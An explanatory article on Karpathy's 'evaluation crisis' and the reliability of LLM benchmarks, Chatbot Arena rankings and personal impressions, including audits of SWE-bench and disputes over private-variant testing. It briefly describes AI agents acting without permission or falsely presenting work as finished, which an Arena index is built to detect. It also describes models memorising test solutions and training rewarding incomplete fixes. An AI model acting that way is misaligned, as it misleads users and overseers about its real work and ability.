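# Karpathy's "evaluation crisis": which measures of language models can be trusted?

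## What did Karpathy say, and what prompted it?

In March 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used the phrase "evaluation crisis" to describe the state of measuring large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies release new models every few months, usually with a table of test scores. Customers look at the scores when choosing a product, researchers when choosing what to work on, and policymakers when trying to judge how capable the technology has become. Karpathy went through the usual measures one by one and concluded that he could no longer tell from them how good the newest models were.

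Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and then director of AI at the carmaker Tesla until 2022. He has since become one of the field's most widely followed teachers. When he wrote the post, he was running his own education start-up and worked for none of the companies whose models he was judging. He later joined Anthropic, OpenAI's rival and the maker of Claude, in May 2026, as Axios reported in *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026).

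### How people test language models

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A typical one has several hundred or several thousand questions with known answers, and a model's score is the percentage it gets right. The informal alternative, which practitioners call a vibe check, is to try a new model on a few prompts of one's own and form an impression. In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) calls this anecdotal method neither very scalable nor scientific. Benchmarks became the standard because anyone can rerun a public one and compare the scores.

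But benchmarks become less useful as they saturate, meaning that the top models all score so near the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) defines a benchmark as saturated once a critical mass of models has passed 90% accuracy. Benchmarks are saturating faster than they used to. GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks from 2018, lasted a year before researchers considered it solved, and models matched human performance on its harder successor, SuperGLUE, within two years of its creation in 2019, according to TIME.

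Contamination is a different fault and can spoil even a benchmark that is still hard. It happens when the questions or answers get into a model's training data, so the model can score well by recalling them. Public benchmarks are vulnerable because developers train their models on text gathered from the internet. The obvious defence is a private evaluation, whose questions the tester keeps from the public and the developers, but then outsiders cannot check the test.

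### The release of GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. It was the largest model the company had trained, and the forecaster Eli Lifland put its price at 15 times that of its predecessor, GPT-4o. The systems then setting records in mathematics and programming were "reasoning models" such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering. GPT-4.5 did not do this, and its improvement came mainly from more pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned at the launch that it "won't crush benchmarks" and spoke of "a different kind of intelligence".

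GPT-4.5's scores did point in several directions, even if OpenAI invited suspicion by explaining away the low ones in advance. *On GPT-4.5* (2025), a long survey of the release by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, shows how mixed they were. On SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, GPT-4.5 got 62.5%, against 47% for o1 and 38.2% for GPT-4o. On SWE-Bench, a test of programming, it did worse than the reasoning models and far worse than Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Someone who looked at only one of these tests would have formed a firm view of the model, but a different one depending on the test.

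OpenAI's testers showed a modest preference for GPT-4.5, choosing it over GPT-4o on 63% of professional queries. Nathan Labenz, an AI commentator whom Mowshowitz quotes, converted this into Elo points, the rating scale used in chess and by the public ranking site Chatbot Arena. A win rate of p corresponds to a lead of 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p)) points, so 63% is a lead of about 92. The original GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3.5 70% of the time, a lead of about 147. By this measure GPT-4.5 was a real improvement, but a smaller one than people had expected from its name and price.

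Users disagreed about whether GPT-4.5 was an improvement at all. The economist Tyler Cowen was more positive about it than almost anyone he had read, and saw it as an attempt to improve on aesthetics alone. Others called it the first model that could actually write, or the best model anywhere. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the field, called it "mostly a nothing burger" on the afternoon of its release, and another commentator called it OpenAI's first big failure. Jaime Sevilla, who studies trends in AI, noted that people were unimpressed even though GPT-4.5 had gained about 20 points over GPT-4o on both GPQA, a test of expert-level science questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition. Past experience suggested that ten times more training computation would raise a model's GPQA score by about 10 points.

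The model cost far more but did not do clearly better on the tests. Marcus considered it a disappointment, while Altman thought the tests missed what it was good at. Mowshowitz agreed with Altman about the benchmarks but granted that performance outside matters of taste was "clearly disappointing". Ethan Mollick, who writes about the uses of AI, thought OpenAI was partly to blame for the confusion. He argued that critical thinking and idea generation can be measured, but the company had published the same coding and exam-style scores as always.

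### The post, judgement by judgement

Karpathy replied to all this on X on 2 March 2025, at 18:29 UTC (calculated from the post number, which encodes the time of posting). By the next day the technology talk show TBPN was discussing his post, as TBPN Digest's *Timeline* (2025) records. In the short post, he judges some measures much more harshly than others.

He began with MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to physics. He wrote that it had been useful for a few years, but "that's long over". This is the least controversial item on his list. MMLU was the dominant general benchmark through 2023, until leading models consistently passed 90%. By the time Karpathy wrote, researchers had already built replacements, including MMLU-Pro, which has more questions that demand reasoning, and LiveBench, which adds new problems every month to reduce the chance that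 models have trained on them.

Of the measures he discussed, Karpathy was most positive about SWE-Bench Verified, which he called "great" but "too narrow". Each task is a real fault report from an open-source software project, and the model has to change the code so that the project's tests pass. Human reviewers have checked that the tasks are fair. But a test of software repair cannot show whether a model writes better prose or gives better advice, which were the qualities at issue with GPT-4.5.

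On Chatbot Arena he was harsher, and more personal. Visitors to the site type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into a ranking. Nobody can saturate a contest of this kind, because the models compete with each other and there is no ceiling. They can still overfit to it, meaning that a developer can tune a model to win there without making it better elsewhere. Karpathy named three methods:

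- "Prompt mining". The Arena sends its visitors' prompts to the companies' own servers for an answer, so a company can collect them and learn what voters tend to ask.
- "Private evals bombardment", by which he probably meant entering many unreleased versions of a model to see which does best. Simon Willison, a software developer, described the effect on his weblog that April: a vendor that can submit dozens of test models and pick the highest scorer will naturally crowd the top of the chart.
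- Using the rankings as a training signal, which Karpathy considered worse than the rest. Here the company trains the model directly towards whatever voters reward. Willison's examples were bulleted lists and answers of a particular length, neither of which need have much to do with quality.

Even so, Karpathy thought the Arena was "still ~ok" for lack of anything better, but declining. Mowshowitz called it mostly useless by then, though he was surprised at how long it had held up.

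Karpathy also wondered in brackets whether the labs' attention to the Arena was "partly my fault?", presumably because he had promoted it himself. In December 2023 he told his followers on X that he pretty much trusted only two evaluations of language models, Chatbot Arena and the comments section of r/LocalLlama, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own computers. Praise from someone so widely read gives companies a reason to try to climb a ranking, though it is impossible to say how much his endorsement contributed.

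Karpathy's one hopeful item was the growing number of private evaluations, "an ensemble of which might be one promising path forward". Combining them is attractive partly because each test has its own quirks and mistakes, and if these are independent they tend to cancel in the average. Kearns makes the same argument for pooling many mathematics benchmarks to estimate mathematical ability. The argument fails where the tests all miss the same thing. Twenty private tests of coding and science would have missed GPT-4.5's writing, just as one would. Mowshowitz could half imagine a test for the model's particular strengths, but did not know how to stop developers gaming it once they knew too much about it.

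Without good comprehensive tests, Karpathy had turned to vibe checks, his own impressions of the models. He now feared that these were misleading because of confirmation bias and samples that were too small. Suppose GPT-4.5 gives a better answer than GPT-4o 63% of the time, as OpenAI's testers found. Someone who compares the two on five independent prompts still has about a 27% chance of seeing GPT-4o win the majority. With 51 prompts the chance drops to about 3%, but few people try that many before they post an opinion. More prompts do not, however, correct confirmation bias in a judge who knows which model is which and already has a favourite. Karpathy had a recent reason to doubt his impressions. When he showed the public unlabelled pairs of answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, voters preferred GPT-4's in four cases out of five.

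He closed with the admission that "I don't really know how good these models are right now."

### What he did not claim

Karpathy was complaining about the measures of language models, and his post made no judgment about whether the models were still improving. Unreliable measures would give him no grounds for saying that progress had stopped. Many other people did judge the models in the week of GPT-4.5's release. Marcus treated the release as proof that adding data and computation was reaching its limits. Lifland said he now expected advanced AI to arrive later, at least provisionally, and his fellow forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his own forecast slightly later.

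Karpathy's first impression of GPT-4.5 was mildly favourable. He thought the step from GPT-4 resembled the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, with everything about 20% better and no single leap one could point to. An improvement spread thinly over many abilities is hard to detect with a narrow test or a handful of prompts, so his impression is consistent with his complaint about evaluation. He did not become a sceptic afterwards. In early 2026 he wrote, in a post that Willison quotes, about a new layer of software on top of AI agents (programs that let a language model carry out tasks by itself). The team he joined Anthropic to start is meant to use Claude to speed up the research behind its successors.

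His post also leaves open whether "how good" has a single answer. Mowshowitz doubted that it does. He argued that a large enough gap in ability outweighs everything else, but that none of the leading models of early 2025 was "better" or "worse" in general, since one would be ahead at code and another at conversation. If he is right, some of what Karpathy saw as a failure of measurement came from asking for one number where several were needed. This doesn't explain the overfitting, which would corrupt separate scores too.

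### The phrase and its forerunners

The phrase travelled quickly, and its meaning loosened on the way. TBPN Digest's summary moves from Karpathy's doubts to the view that the only metric that matters is the App Store rankings and whether people actually switch products. That is a measure of commercial success, which also depends on price, habit and marketing, and Karpathy had not proposed it. In June 2025 MIT Technology Review ran an article under the headline *Can we fix AI's evaluation crisis?*

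Academics also took up the term. Kearns uses "The evaluation crisis" as a section heading and attributes it to "some researchers", though Karpathy's post is the only source he cites for it. His version is broader and includes wrong answer keys and scores that can shift drastically when a question is reworded or the names in an arithmetic problem are changed. He also worries about consequences that Karpathy did not mention, such as harm to patients when hospitals rely on inflated scores. Most usefully, he connects the problem to construct validity, a term from psychology for the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. He points out that users care whether a model can do mathematics, not how it does on a particular set of questions.

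Little of this was new in March 2025. Eight months earlier, The Markup's *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests* (2024) had quoted Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University calling the benchmarks "pretty fundamentally broken". In the same article, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, explained that poor benchmarks survive because people want to compare a new model with previous ones, which makes a widely used test hard to abandon. Anyone persuaded by these complaints about benchmarks could still rely on the Arena's voters or on their own experience of a model, and Karpathy had tried both.

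## Why do benchmark scores stop being informative?

Benchmark scores can stop being informative because of saturation, contamination or benchmaxxing, and fixing one of these problems often doesn't help with the others. Karpathy meant different problems when he called MMLU finished and when he accused companies of tuning models for Chatbot Arena.

When a benchmark is saturated, the order of the top models depends largely on luck, even if the scores were obtained fairly. This shows when the gaps between those models are smaller than the margin of error. Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic treated the science test GPQA Diamond as saturated when its June 2026 models reached 94%.

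Contamination pushes a score above the model's real ability. Testers can look for it by asking a model to recite a question or its solution, or by comparing results on questions from before and after the end of its training data. They can also sort questions by how closely they resemble the training text. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan that sorted two sets of short programming exercises, HumanEval and MBPP, in this way. Scores on the exercises most and least similar to the training text differed by 32% to 62.5%. Some of that gap may not be due to contamination, since common exercises are often easy.

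Benchmaxxing also raises the score, but the model can actually do the tasks. Its developer has trained it so heavily on that kind of task that the score no longer predicts how well it does on similar ones. A search for copied questions would find none, so the evidence has to come from other tests of the same ability, on which the model does worse than its benchmark score suggests. Even then, outsiders can seldom prove that the developer deliberately trained the model to score well on the benchmark.

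### What a two-point lead is worth

If model A scores 90% on a benchmark of 500 tasks and model B scores 92%, B has solved 10 more tasks than A. Other tasks of the same kind would have given slightly different scores, and the standard error measures how much a score typically shifts for this reason. For a score p on n tasks it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which comes to 1.34 percentage points for A and 1.21 for B. If the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(1.34² + 1.21²), or about 1.8 points, so B's lead is about 1.1 standard errors. Two equally good models would show a gap at least this large about 27% of the time, so the ranking may well be noise.

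The two results are correlated, though, because both models faced the same tasks and tend to fail the same ones, so it is more informative to compare them task by task. Only the tasks that one model solved and the other failed help to rank them. Suppose there are 20 of these, of which B solved 15 and A solved 5. If the models were equally good, each of the 20 would be a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4% of the time, so the two-point lead is now fairly good evidence that B is better. If the models had instead disagreed on 70 tasks, with B solving 40 and A solving 30, the lead would be the same, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 28% of the time. A launch table gives only the totals, so its readers cannot tell which case applies.

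Published margins of error help a little. The company Mercor gave them for its programming test APEX-SWE in *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 65.5%, and the next four models scored between 40.8% and 45.3%, all with margins of more than six points either way. Fable 5 is clearly ahead, but the other four are too close to rank from these totals.

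Wrong answer keys complicate the comparison further. If the key is wrong for 25 of the 500 tasks, a model that answers everything correctly scores 95%. A's 50 failures and B's 40 then each include 25 correct answers marked wrong, which leaves 25 real failures for A and 15 for B. B appeared to make 20% fewer mistakes than A, but it actually made 40% fewer. A model can score above 95% on such a test only by giving some of the same wrong answers as the key, either by luck or because it was exposed to the key.

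### What became of MMLU and SWE-Bench Verified

MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, each with four possible answers. The score is the percentage of answers that match the key, so guessing earns about 25%. Gema and colleagues rechecked a sample by hand to build a corrected version, MMLU-Redux, and estimated that about 6.5% of the questions contain an error. If so, the leading models were already close to the highest meaningful score when they passed 90%. MMLU is now used mainly in derived versions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, has a section on a multilingual version but none on the original.

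SWE-bench Verified also stopped being informative. In the original SWE-bench, from 2023, models must fix faults reported in 12 Python projects. Hidden tests decide the result. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the fault is fixed, while others check that nothing else has broken. A model gets credit for a task only if it passes all the tests. Many of the original tasks were unfair or unclear, so in 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 tasks, and kept 500 for SWE-bench Verified.

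That review missed many faulty tasks. By February 2026, the top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were to blame for the remaining failures. It audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers examining each, and published the results in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The engineers found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%), or about 16% of the whole benchmark. Most often, the tests were too narrow. One task could be passed only by creating a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task description. Other tests were too broad, such as one that checked fixes for three bugs when the description mentioned only one.

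OpenAI also found contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, and in one of them its written reasoning drew on the project's later release notes. OpenAI had another model, GPT-5, question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task over 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks, and in one case Gemini did so from the task's ID alone. GPT-5 could see the solutions and might have revealed them, although another model checked for this in the strongest cases. OpenAI published examples of memorised tasks but no count, so it is unclear how much memorisation raised the scores.

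OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and urged other developers to do the same. Anthropic kept reporting them for a while. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0% and Claude Mythos 5 scored 95.5%, according to a table that R&D World (2026) compiled from the companies' documents. The table has no score for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The two Claude models are the same model with different safeguards, so the half-point gap doesn't indicate a difference in ability.

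These scores are hard to reconcile with the audit. If the 82 faulty tasks were impossible, no model could honestly score above about 84%. A score of 95% means 475 solved tasks, and at least 57 of them must be among those 82. One explanation is that the models memorized the answers. The models may also have become good at guessing what hidden tests require, and the engineers may have been too quick to call tasks impossible. OpenAI itself described the tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", which allows for both of the last two explanations.

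Anthropic's September system card has a section on the Pro, Multilingual and Multimodal versions of SWE-bench, but none on Verified. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026), which introduced a new programming model from the company Cognition in July, also leaves out Verified.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement, but the recommendation lasted only five months. Scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited it too, and estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some of the faults lower scores, but others inflate them because the tests check so little that an incomplete fix passes. A model can therefore score above 70%.

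By then the companies were acknowledging part of the problem. Ganhotra points out that the launch materials for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both included notes about possible memorisation next to their SWE-bench scores. The essay proposes a rule, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone publishing a score would have to report what reviewers had checked and removed, list any unstated requirements in the tests, and give a second score for any cleaner part of the benchmark. A second score would have been especially useful for the June results, because it would have shown how the models did on tasks that the auditors had not faulted.

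### How common is saturation?

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 text benchmarks for saturation and recorded 14 properties of each, including its age, size, languages and who wrote the questions. They call a benchmark saturated when its scores can't reliably distinguish the top models and are close to the apparent ceiling. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index is close to 1 when the gap is small relative to its standard error, and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or more, so they concluded that nearly half are saturated.

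That count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error. They replace the number of questions with its square root so that a few enormous benchmarks do not dominate the results. MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, therefore counts as if it had about 22. Its top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, and its index is 0.92, or "very high". With the ordinary formula from the example above, the same scores give an index of about 0.14, which falls in their "low" category. When they tried the ordinary formula, the order of the benchmarks changed little, but only 18% stayed in the same category. Their study is therefore better evidence of how benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many are saturated.

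A benchmark's age and size predicted saturation most consistently. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, although this trend was not statistically significant by itself. The effect of size is partly built into the index, because more questions reduce the standard error.

Benchmarks assembled by experts held up better than others of similar age. The crowdsourced ones were older on average, so Akhtar and colleagues do not treat the benefit as proven. What the experts do probably matters too. For SWE-Bench Verified, they checked tasks that programmers had originally written for one another. After SWE-Bench Pro failed, OpenAI called for experienced developers to write tasks specifically as tests.

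The study found no measurable difference in saturation between private and public benchmarks, but this is weak evidence against private evaluations, the one item Karpathy was hopeful about. Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if none of the four had been saturated, chance alone would produce that result about 6% of the time, so the study had little power to detect a benefit. Keeping questions private is also meant to prevent contamination, which the index does not measure. If five models all score 98% on a private test, the test is saturated even if none of them trained on its questions.

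The finding therefore leaves Karpathy's hope mostly intact, but it suggests that private tests also become less informative over time and need replacing. It also matters who keeps the questions secret, because Karpathy's idea only works if the developers can't see them. OpenAI, however, announced GPT-5.5 with a score of 73.1% on its own internal programming test, against 68.5% for its predecessor, and disclosed nothing about the test's contents. As Ganhotra says of such tests, nobody outside the company can check the score.

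### Karpathy's argument of December 2025

In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, published nine months after his "evaluation crisis" post, Karpathy (2025) describes a "general apathy and loss of trust in benchmarks" and attributes it to the way companies now train their models.

The method is reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). A model attempts a task many times, a program checks each answer, and training makes whatever worked more likely. In a November 2025 post that Willison quotes, Karpathy wrote that such training is possible only if the model can start again from scratch, make many attempts, and have each one rewarded automatically.

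Almost every benchmark meets these conditions because it consists of tasks that a model can attempt repeatedly and a program can mark. Automatic marking makes benchmarks inexpensive to run, but it also lets developers easily train models on them.

A company can train its model on tasks similar to a benchmark's without using the benchmark's own questions. It can write these tasks itself or have a model generate them as synthetic data, which Karpathy considers a weaker form of the same approach. For example, to raise a score on SWE-Bench Verified, it could train on thousands of bug reports from other open-source projects, along with their tests. Karpathy thinks teams in the labs inevitably do this around each benchmark, so models become unusually good at the kinds of tasks being tested. "Training on the test set is a new art form," he writes. He ends by asking what it would look like to beat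 every benchmark and still not have AI with general, human-level ability.

The mechanism is plausible, but Karpathy names no company and gives no figures. He also credits RLVR with most of the real progress of 2025, so training close to a benchmark cannot be a fault in itself. The higher score is deserved if practice on fault reports makes a model better at programming in general, but misleading if it helps only with fault reports from well-known Python projects. Karpathy offers no measurement of how far the practice carries over. He is also too generous in calling the rewards "non-gameable", because a company that trained a model on tests as lax as some of those in SWE-Bench Pro would be rewarding it for unfinished work.

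The launch results for Cognition's new model are consistent with both benchmaxxing and honest improvement, which shows how hard it is to judge such a case from outside. Cognition applied further reinforcement learning to Kimi K2.7, and it also makes FrontierCode, one of the benchmarks in its launch table. Compared with Kimi K2.7 Code, the new model scored 12 points higher on FrontierCode, 9 on Terminal-Bench and 4 on SWE-Bench Multilingual. The largest gain was on Cognition's own test, as Karpathy would predict, but Kimi also had far more room to improve there, having scored only 30%. Measured by the share of failures eliminated, the largest gain was on Terminal-Bench, at about a third.

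### Do fresh questions solve the problem?

One reply to Karpathy is that a model must have real ability if it does well on a benchmark whose questions keep changing, such as LiveBench, because it cannot be remembering the answers to new questions. Similarly, LiveCodeBench records the date of each programming problem so that testers can pick out those a model cannot have seen.

This is a strong defence against contamination as long as the questions stay new. It does much less to prevent saturation. In Akhtar and colleagues' data, LiveBench's top five models were within 1.1 points of one another, and its index was 0.99. This result does not depend on their unusual formula, since the ordinary one still gives about 0.7. The top score was only about 79%, so the models still had room to improve. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, because a better generation of models could spread the scores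 out again. LiveCodeBench had a lower index of 0.77.

Fresh questions help least against benchmaxxing, because a company that can't train on next month's questions can still train on last month's and thousands more like them. LiveBench marks answers automatically against known solutions, so Karpathy's argument fully applies to it. A high score rules out simple recall and shows that the model can solve new problems of that type, which may be enough for someone who needs exactly those problems solved. But it is weak evidence about other types of problems, where a benchmaxxed model would fall short.

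To catch that, testers have to change the kind of task as well as the questions. They then can't compare new models with earlier ones unless they can run the earlier models on the new tasks too.

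## Can human judgement replace test scores?

People can judge an answer to any question, even one without an answer key, so their judgement seems harder to train for than a fixed test. Karpathy had relied on the votes at Chatbot Arena and on his own impressions, and in April 2025 he suggested looking at what paying customers choose. All of these show what people prefer, which is not always the better answer.

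### How the Arena turns votes into ratings

The Arena looks for the set of ratings that best explains all its votes together. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, in which the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Two models with equal ratings each win half the time. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes, and a lead of 200 points about 76%. Unlike a win percentage, the method accounts for the strength of a model's opponents. It can also rank two models that have never been compared directly, as long as comparisons with other models link them.

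The ratings are estimates, because the votes are a sample. Between evenly matched models, one percentage point in the win rate corresponds to about 7 rating points. After 1,000 votes, the minimum the Arena now requires, the standard error is about 11 rating points. The method also assumes that if model A usually beats model B and B usually beats model C, then A usually beats C. This assumption can fail if A is best at code and C is best at conversation.

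### The Llama 4 episode

*Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* recounts that Meta's new model, Llama 4 Maverick, rose to second place on the leaderboard in April 2025. The version ranked there was an experimental one that Meta had customised to please human judges, not the one it had released. According to the data-labelling company Surge AI, when this version was asked "what time is it?", it replied with bulleted options, bold text and emojis but did not give the time.

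The Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and added the released version to the leaderboard. It said in a statement, which Willison (2025) reposted, that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. A few weeks later, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in a podcast interview excerpted by Willison (2025) that it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick for the top of the rankings. He had a reason to play down a leaderboard on which his released model did badly, but the experimental version had come second. For at least one company, this comes close to confirming Karpathy's worst accusation, that developers train models towards whatever voters reward.

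Surge AI also reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, the winning answer included a made-up claim about *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge AI sells human ratings, so it has a financial interest in the result. Random votes would have produced about the same level of disagreement, yet the Arena's votes as a whole separate strong models from weak ones. Either the 500 votes involved unusually close comparisons, or the voters consistently reward something that Surge AI does not.

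### Does private testing distort the rankings?

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) made a much broader case against the Arena in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They combined records of about 2 million battles and examined 243 models from 42 developers. They found that Meta had 27 private variants competing under anonymous labels in the month before Llama 4's release, and that Google had 10 between January and March. A developer could keep the losing variants' scores to itself. Karpathy had probably meant this kind of testing by "bombardment".

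Picking the highest-scoring variant inflates its score even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose 27 variants have the same true strength, and each measured rating has a standard error of 10 points. Some will score too high by chance. The highest of 27 draws from a normal distribution is on average about two standard deviations above the mean, so the top variant's rating would be about 20 points too high on average.

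To test this on the real leaderboard, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena's organisers replied in *Our response* that the margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer who publishes only the higher score takes advantage of this noise.

The two sides also disagreed about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues give inconsistent figures from their simulation, reporting a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. The Arena objected that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily, and estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The Arena's estimate is plausible, because the standard error with 3,000 votes is about 6 points,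 so the best of 50 equally good variants would score about 14 points too high by chance.

The Arena added that the bias disappears as people vote on the released model. That is true of the part caused by luck, but real variants also differ in how much voters like them. If the true ratings of the 27 variants had a standard deviation of 20 points, the apparent winner would score about 45 points above the average. About 36 of those points would reflect a real preference among voters, and later votes could remove only the 9 that came from luck. The Arena regards finding the preferred variant as a benefit of testing. But if voters prefer it for its bullet points and emojis, the 36 points are overfitting that more votes will not correct.

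Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, was disappointed by an earlier reply in which the Arena stressed that it published scores only for released models. He thought this missed the point about cherry-picking. He wanted a footnote beside the top model with the number of variants its developer had tested and the score of each.

### Who gets the votes and prompts?

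Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of the Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) together received 29.7%. This was partly because the Arena showed some models more often than others. On some days a single Google or OpenAI model took part in 34% of all battles, while no model from the start-up Reka exceeded 3.3%. The Arena said it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

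The prompts are useful to developers because visitors submit some of them again. Of the prompts that the AI company Cohere received through the Arena in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To estimate how much training on such data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples coming from the Arena. They compared each copy with a Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena prompts. As the share of Arena data increased, the win rate against the Llama model rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%, a relative gain of 112%, but scores on MMLU did not improve.

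The Arena objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge, so the experiment can't establish how human voters would respond. ArenaHard's rankings normally follow the Arena's closely, but the AI judge might rate a model trained on Arena data more highly than people would. The experiment is good evidence that training on the data helps with Arena-style prompts, but weaker evidence of how many places a developer could gain in the Arena's rankings.

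Singh and colleagues also found that the Arena had silently retired 205 of the 243 models by almost ceasing to show them, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. Visitors' prompts change over time, but a retired model keeps a rating based on old prompts, and its old battles still affect other models' ratings. When they simulated a contest between four models, retiring one halfway through changed the final order.

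Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had entered its own models and suspected that the Arena was showing one of them too rarely. They disclosed this and said this suspicion had prompted the study. The Arena answered that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January, more than it had helped OpenAI or xAI test. It did not dispute the count of 27 Meta variants.

### What the Arena has changed

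The Arena has since adopted some of the recommendations. It began a public list of retired models in June 2025, according to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists the later changes. In July 2025 the Arena began giving more weight to battles between rarely shown models. Since September 2025 it has marked the scores of models that competed anonymously before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes come in. It also removes votes from people with statistically odd voting patterns. In May 2026 it corrected for a tendency in some battles to favour the answer on the left.

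The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, also forbid a repeat of the Llama 4 switch. A developer that wants a score before releasing a model publicly must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. But developers can still test several variants, and the Arena still shares those results only with them and has not added Willison's footnote.

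The Arena has become a large business. In June, Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that its paid evaluation service was bringing in $100 million a year and that every major lab used the leaderboard. In October, investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Selling evaluations to the companies it ranks gives the Arena a reason to keep private testing attractive, though it doesn't prove that the Arena favours them.

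The Arena has also begun to rely less on votes. In June 2026 it launched a leaderboard for AI agents based on signs such as whether people download a file or ask the agent to try again. A separate index is designed to detect agents that act without permission or falsely present work as finished. Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* show that in November the Arena had AI judges from several labs read whole sessions for that index, partly because users often miss such failures, a problem that counting votes fairly doesn't solve.

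### The blind test of GPT-4.5

A vibe check avoids some of these problems, since an expert can try a model on real work and take time over the answers. But one expert's impressions can be far from the public's, as Karpathy's blind poll showed. GPT-4.5 lost to an older model in four of the poll's five rounds, all of which used humorous prompts. It won 56% of the votes on the first prompt, 43% on the second and 35% on the third, according to Blockchain News' *Comparative Analysis of User Preferences Between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5*.

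The older model was most probably GPT-4. Blockchain News, Mowshowitz and TBPN Digest's *GPT-4.5 reviewed* (2025) all call it that. One post in Mowshowitz's survey says that GPT-4.5 often lost to GPT-4o in "community tests", but that post may refer to a different comparison.

Karpathy preferred GPT-4.5 in all five cases and attributed the difference to "high taste". He had assembled the pairs, though, so he presumably knew which answers came from the new model. Mowshowitz sided with the public on all but one prompt, and in the three cases where he chose the older model, he thought both answers were bad. Another commentator found the difference between the two poems "stark and obvious". There is no agreed standard for a good joke or poem, so it's hard to say whether the voters lacked taste or Karpathy saw what he expected to see.

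The poll is also weak evidence about the models. If both were equally likely to win each round, the older one would win at least four of the five about 19% of the time. More voters would not have helped much, because there were only five prompts. The result is compatible with OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5*, in which testers preferred the new model to GPT-4o on about 57% of queries in two of three categories. A model that wins on 57% of prompts would still lose at least four out of five about 11% of the time.

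### What are personal impressions worth?

The best argument for impressions is that people can notice things nobody has thought to test. Several people Mowshowitz quotes make this argument about GPT-4.5. One says heavy users can recognise behaviour they have not seen in any other model. Another compares judging a model to hiring someone, whose quality becomes clear only after some months of work. Mowshowitz favours combining test scores with close attention to small details, especially new ones.

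He also gives the case against relying on impressions. They rest on few prompts, as Karpathy feared, follow no system, and depend on trusting the judge. Taste can also become circular if it means only what people with taste prefer. Blind comparison is easy to do and removes some of the bias. VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs. GPT-4o* describes a site, built by an anonymous developer in 2025, where people could compare the two models without seeing their names. The results users posted were split. But most vibe checks are not blind, and blinding doesn't fix a small or odd choice of prompts.

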